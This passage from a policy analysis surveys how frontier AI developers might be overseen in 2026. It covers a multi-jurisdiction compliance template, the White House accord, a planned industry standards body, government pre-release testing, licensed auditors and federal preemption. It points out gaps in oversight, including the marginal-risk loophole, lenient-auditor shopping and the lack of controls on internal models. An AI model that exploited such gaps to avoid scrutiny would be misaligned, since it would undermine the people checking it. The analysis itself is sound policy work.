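The developer follows the stricter requirement in each row. Under the template, it runs quick tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, and before giving the model new tools or opening it to new teams. It repeats the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a better model will replace it within a month. A developer that did this for the EU would have most of the evidence it needs for California. The same text should also work in New York if it is detailed enough, and in Illinois once an auditor can check it.

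One clause in the template relies on marginal risk. It requires robust protection against theft only for models at least as capable as some model that anyone can already download. As free models improve, a company may therefore leave more dangerous models without robust protection.

METR says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could complete it, formally meet several legislatures' requirements and still be unsafe, because the template leaves the hardest choices to the company.

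### The White House accord and a planned standards body

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Top tech firms signed an accord agreeing to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

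The accord calls for much the same kind of audit as Illinois's law, including an assessment of internal controls. But a company that ignores the accord breaks no law, and companies have kept the similar promises they made in Seoul unevenly. The accord's most useful part may be its statement that it could "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, because the companies that signed it would find it awkward to argue that the same steps are unworkable as law.

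Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a permanent body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch one by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the administration.

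The case for such a body is fairly strong. The companies have most of the expertise and could update a standard in weeks. A common standard would help with the conditional promises described earlier, because each company could see whether the others had met the same test. Certification could also increase the supply of competent auditors before Illinois needs them.

The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. But nobody has said what the AI body could do to a member that failed a test, or to a company that never joined. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. Three competitors who write the rules together might choose tests that they already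 pass and newcomers can't afford.

Elon Musk has suggested another version, in which the leading American companies and several Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skills to do this and would have little reason to overlook a competitor's mistakes. However, each would learn a lot about the others' unreleased models and could gain from delaying their release. They might also get into the habit of passing one another's models. Rival testing would be useful as extra evidence, but rivals shouldn't decide whether a model is released.

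*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes a more general objection from Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology. Bogen says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. They also need measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the right people, and a duty on the company to fix what they find. The accord and the standards body would supply measurement standards more easily than a duty to fix problems.

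### Government tests and licensed auditors

Microsoft's paper of December 2026 calls for a law requiring government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies would still run their own tests, and qualified third parties would assess less extreme models, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. The paper also proposes that governments set graduated limits on AI that does AI research by itself. Governments would also receive powers in advance to restrict computing power or take stronger control if an ability becomes too dangerous to leave to a private company.

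Government testers may know things that companies don't, especially about weapons, and they don't profit from the release. The practical difficulty is having enough of them. Suppose five developers each release six covered models a year. If each test takes one team eight weeks, the government needs about five teams working all year. If each test takes two weeks, it needs little more than one team, but METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and only had time for a few tests of its own. A backlog would put pressure on the government to approve models it had hardly examined. Microsoft suggests that countries recognise each other's tests where the methods are equivalent, which would save work but would also spread one country's mistakes to the others.

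A test before release also comes too late for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company uses internally and doesn't plan to release. Microsoft's limits on autonomous research could cover such a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, addresses the problem more directly. It lists ten gaps in the British rules, including the lack of controls on internal use, training and containment.

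The committee first identifies a need to define the harms and the acceptable risks, which the American state laws leave to companies. It also finds that the government lacks legal powers to access models, require incident reports and stop a dangerous system. AISI may test models as thoroughly as any government body, but without these powers its access depends on developers' cooperation. The committee's list is a good description of what a complete law would contain, but a committee of Parliament can't make law, and the government can reject its advice.

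Two proposals in the US Congress focus on outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed evaluators in their development process, as Anthropic has done voluntarily with METR. The draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire as auditors (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar arrangement is feasible.

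Licensing auditors would let the government exclude incompetent ones, and the threat of losing a licence would give auditors some reason to be strict. But if developers can choose among the licensed auditors, they can all hire the most lenient one, even if all the others are strict. The government could avoid this by assigning auditors itself, at random or in rotation, with developers paying for the audits.

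The effect of a federal law would also depend on whether it overrode state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules require equivalent audits, but Congress could override that condition too. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed making SB 53 the national standard before Illinois passed its law, partly because SB 53 lacks verification. A federal law that copied SB 53 and blocked stricter state laws would end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place.
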